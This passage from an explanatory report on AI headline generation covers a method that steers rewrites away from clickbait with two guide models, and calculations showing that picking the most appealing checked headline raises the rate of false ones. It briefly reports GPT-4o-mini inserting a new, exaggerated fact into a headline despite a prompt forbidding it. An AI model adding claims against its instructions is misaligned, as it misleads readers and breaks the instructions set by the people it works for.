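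FPPS also requires access to the model's hidden states, so a company that builds on a closed commercial model can't add it. A more practical option is a router that decides, before the model starts to answer, whether to retrieve any memories. It makes much the same choice as the hard version and has the same weakness with mixed questions.

### Steering a headline away from clickbait

Limiting the reader's data doesn't stop a generator from exaggerating for everybody. Aperstein, Halifa and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait*, address this problem with a system that isn't fitted to individual readers. They argue that clickbait is the excessive use of legitimate techniques, and they list ten, with an acceptable and an excessive form of each. For example, a headline may hold back some details to arouse interest as long as it keeps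 the central fact.

The system rewrites a neutral headline one word at a time. The language model proposes possible next words, and two smaller models, called guides, judge how the headline would develop with each. One guide favours engaging wording and the other penalises clickbait. In simplified form:

score of a word = P(word) × P(engaging) × P(not clickbait)

Suppose the headline so far is "Rose", and the model gives "ties" a probability of 0.5 and "stuns" 0.3. The first guide rates them 0.4 and 0.8 for engagement. Multiplying each probability by its rating gives "stuns" the higher score, 0.24 to 0.20. If the second guide then gives "ties" a 0.9 chance of avoiding clickbait and "stuns" 0.3, multiplying by these as well gives "ties" the higher score, 0.18 to 0.07. An editor can adjust the weight of each guide without retraining the language model.

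The training data may make it hard to find a middle ground between plain and exaggerated headlines. Aperstein and colleagues took neutral headlines from Reuters and had GPT-4o-mini write a clickbait version of each, using up to three named techniques. The collection contains plain headlines and exaggerated ones, but none of the moderate, acceptable forms in their list. Both guides were trained on the same extremes, so the engagement guide may reward much of what the clickbait guide penalises.

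Some of the clickbait versions also change the facts. In one, "The White House budget chief expects delay in hitting debt limit" was rewritten to say that he "reveals shocking delay in debt limit", although the prompt had forbidden new facts. The guides could learn from this pair that "shocking" is a sign of clickbait, but they have no article to compare the headline with. A false headline in neutral wording, such as "Steam Machine price revealed", could pass both guides, so the method needs a separate check for accuracy. The method also gives up some of the attention that stronger wording might attract.

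### Checking the candidates and then choosing the most appealing

A developer can add an accuracy check to any of these generators. The system writes many candidates, a checker removes those that look false, and a second model picks the one the reader is most likely to click. Selecting for clicks can undo part of the accuracy check, even though every text the reader sees has passed it.

Suppose a generator writes 100 candidate headlines, of which 20 are false. If a checker passes 10% of the false headlines and 90% of the true ones, 2 false and 72 true headlines pass. If the system then picked one of these 74 at random, readers would see a false headline 2.7% of the time (2 ÷ 74).

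But the system picks the most appealing headline, and false ones may have an advantage. If each false survivor is *k* times as likely to be picked as each true one, the share of published headlines that are false is:

share false = *k* × false survivors ÷ (*k* × false survivors + true survivors)

With *k* at 5, this is 10 ÷ 82, or 12%, so readers would see false headlines more than four times as often as the checker's results suggest. The table also includes a system with no checker and one with a more realistic checker, which passes 33% of false headlines and 89% of true ones, similar to the commercial models that Hobbs and Hinson tested.

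| Checker | False if picked at random | False if picked for appeal (*k* = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 56% |
| Passes 33% of false, 89% of true | 8.5% | 32% |
| Passes 10% of false, 90% of true | 2.7% | 12% |

Checking is worthwhile, but a developer who measures accuracy before the final choice of headline will get a figure that is too high. The test has to use the headlines that readers receive.

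The value of 5 for *k* is invented, and the real one probably depends on the kind of text. In Hackenburg and colleagues' political conversations, false claims were no more persuasive than true ones, which would put *k* near 1. Baidu's generator gained predicted clicks when it no longer had to be faithful, which suggests a higher value for headlines. False headlines that get past a checker may also be more appealing than the average false headline, because the plausibility that deceives the checker may also attract readers.

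Reversing the two steps can trade personalisation for accuracy. If the system picks the most appealing of the 100 candidates first, the pick is false 56% of the time. The better checker then passes 10% of the false picks and 90% of the true ones. Among the personalised headlines that pass, 12% are still false, as before, but the site can now show the editor's original headline whenever the pick fails. If the originals are accurate, 5.6% of all the headlines shown are false, less than half the rate with the steps in the usual order. However, 54% of the articles appear under the same headline for everyone.
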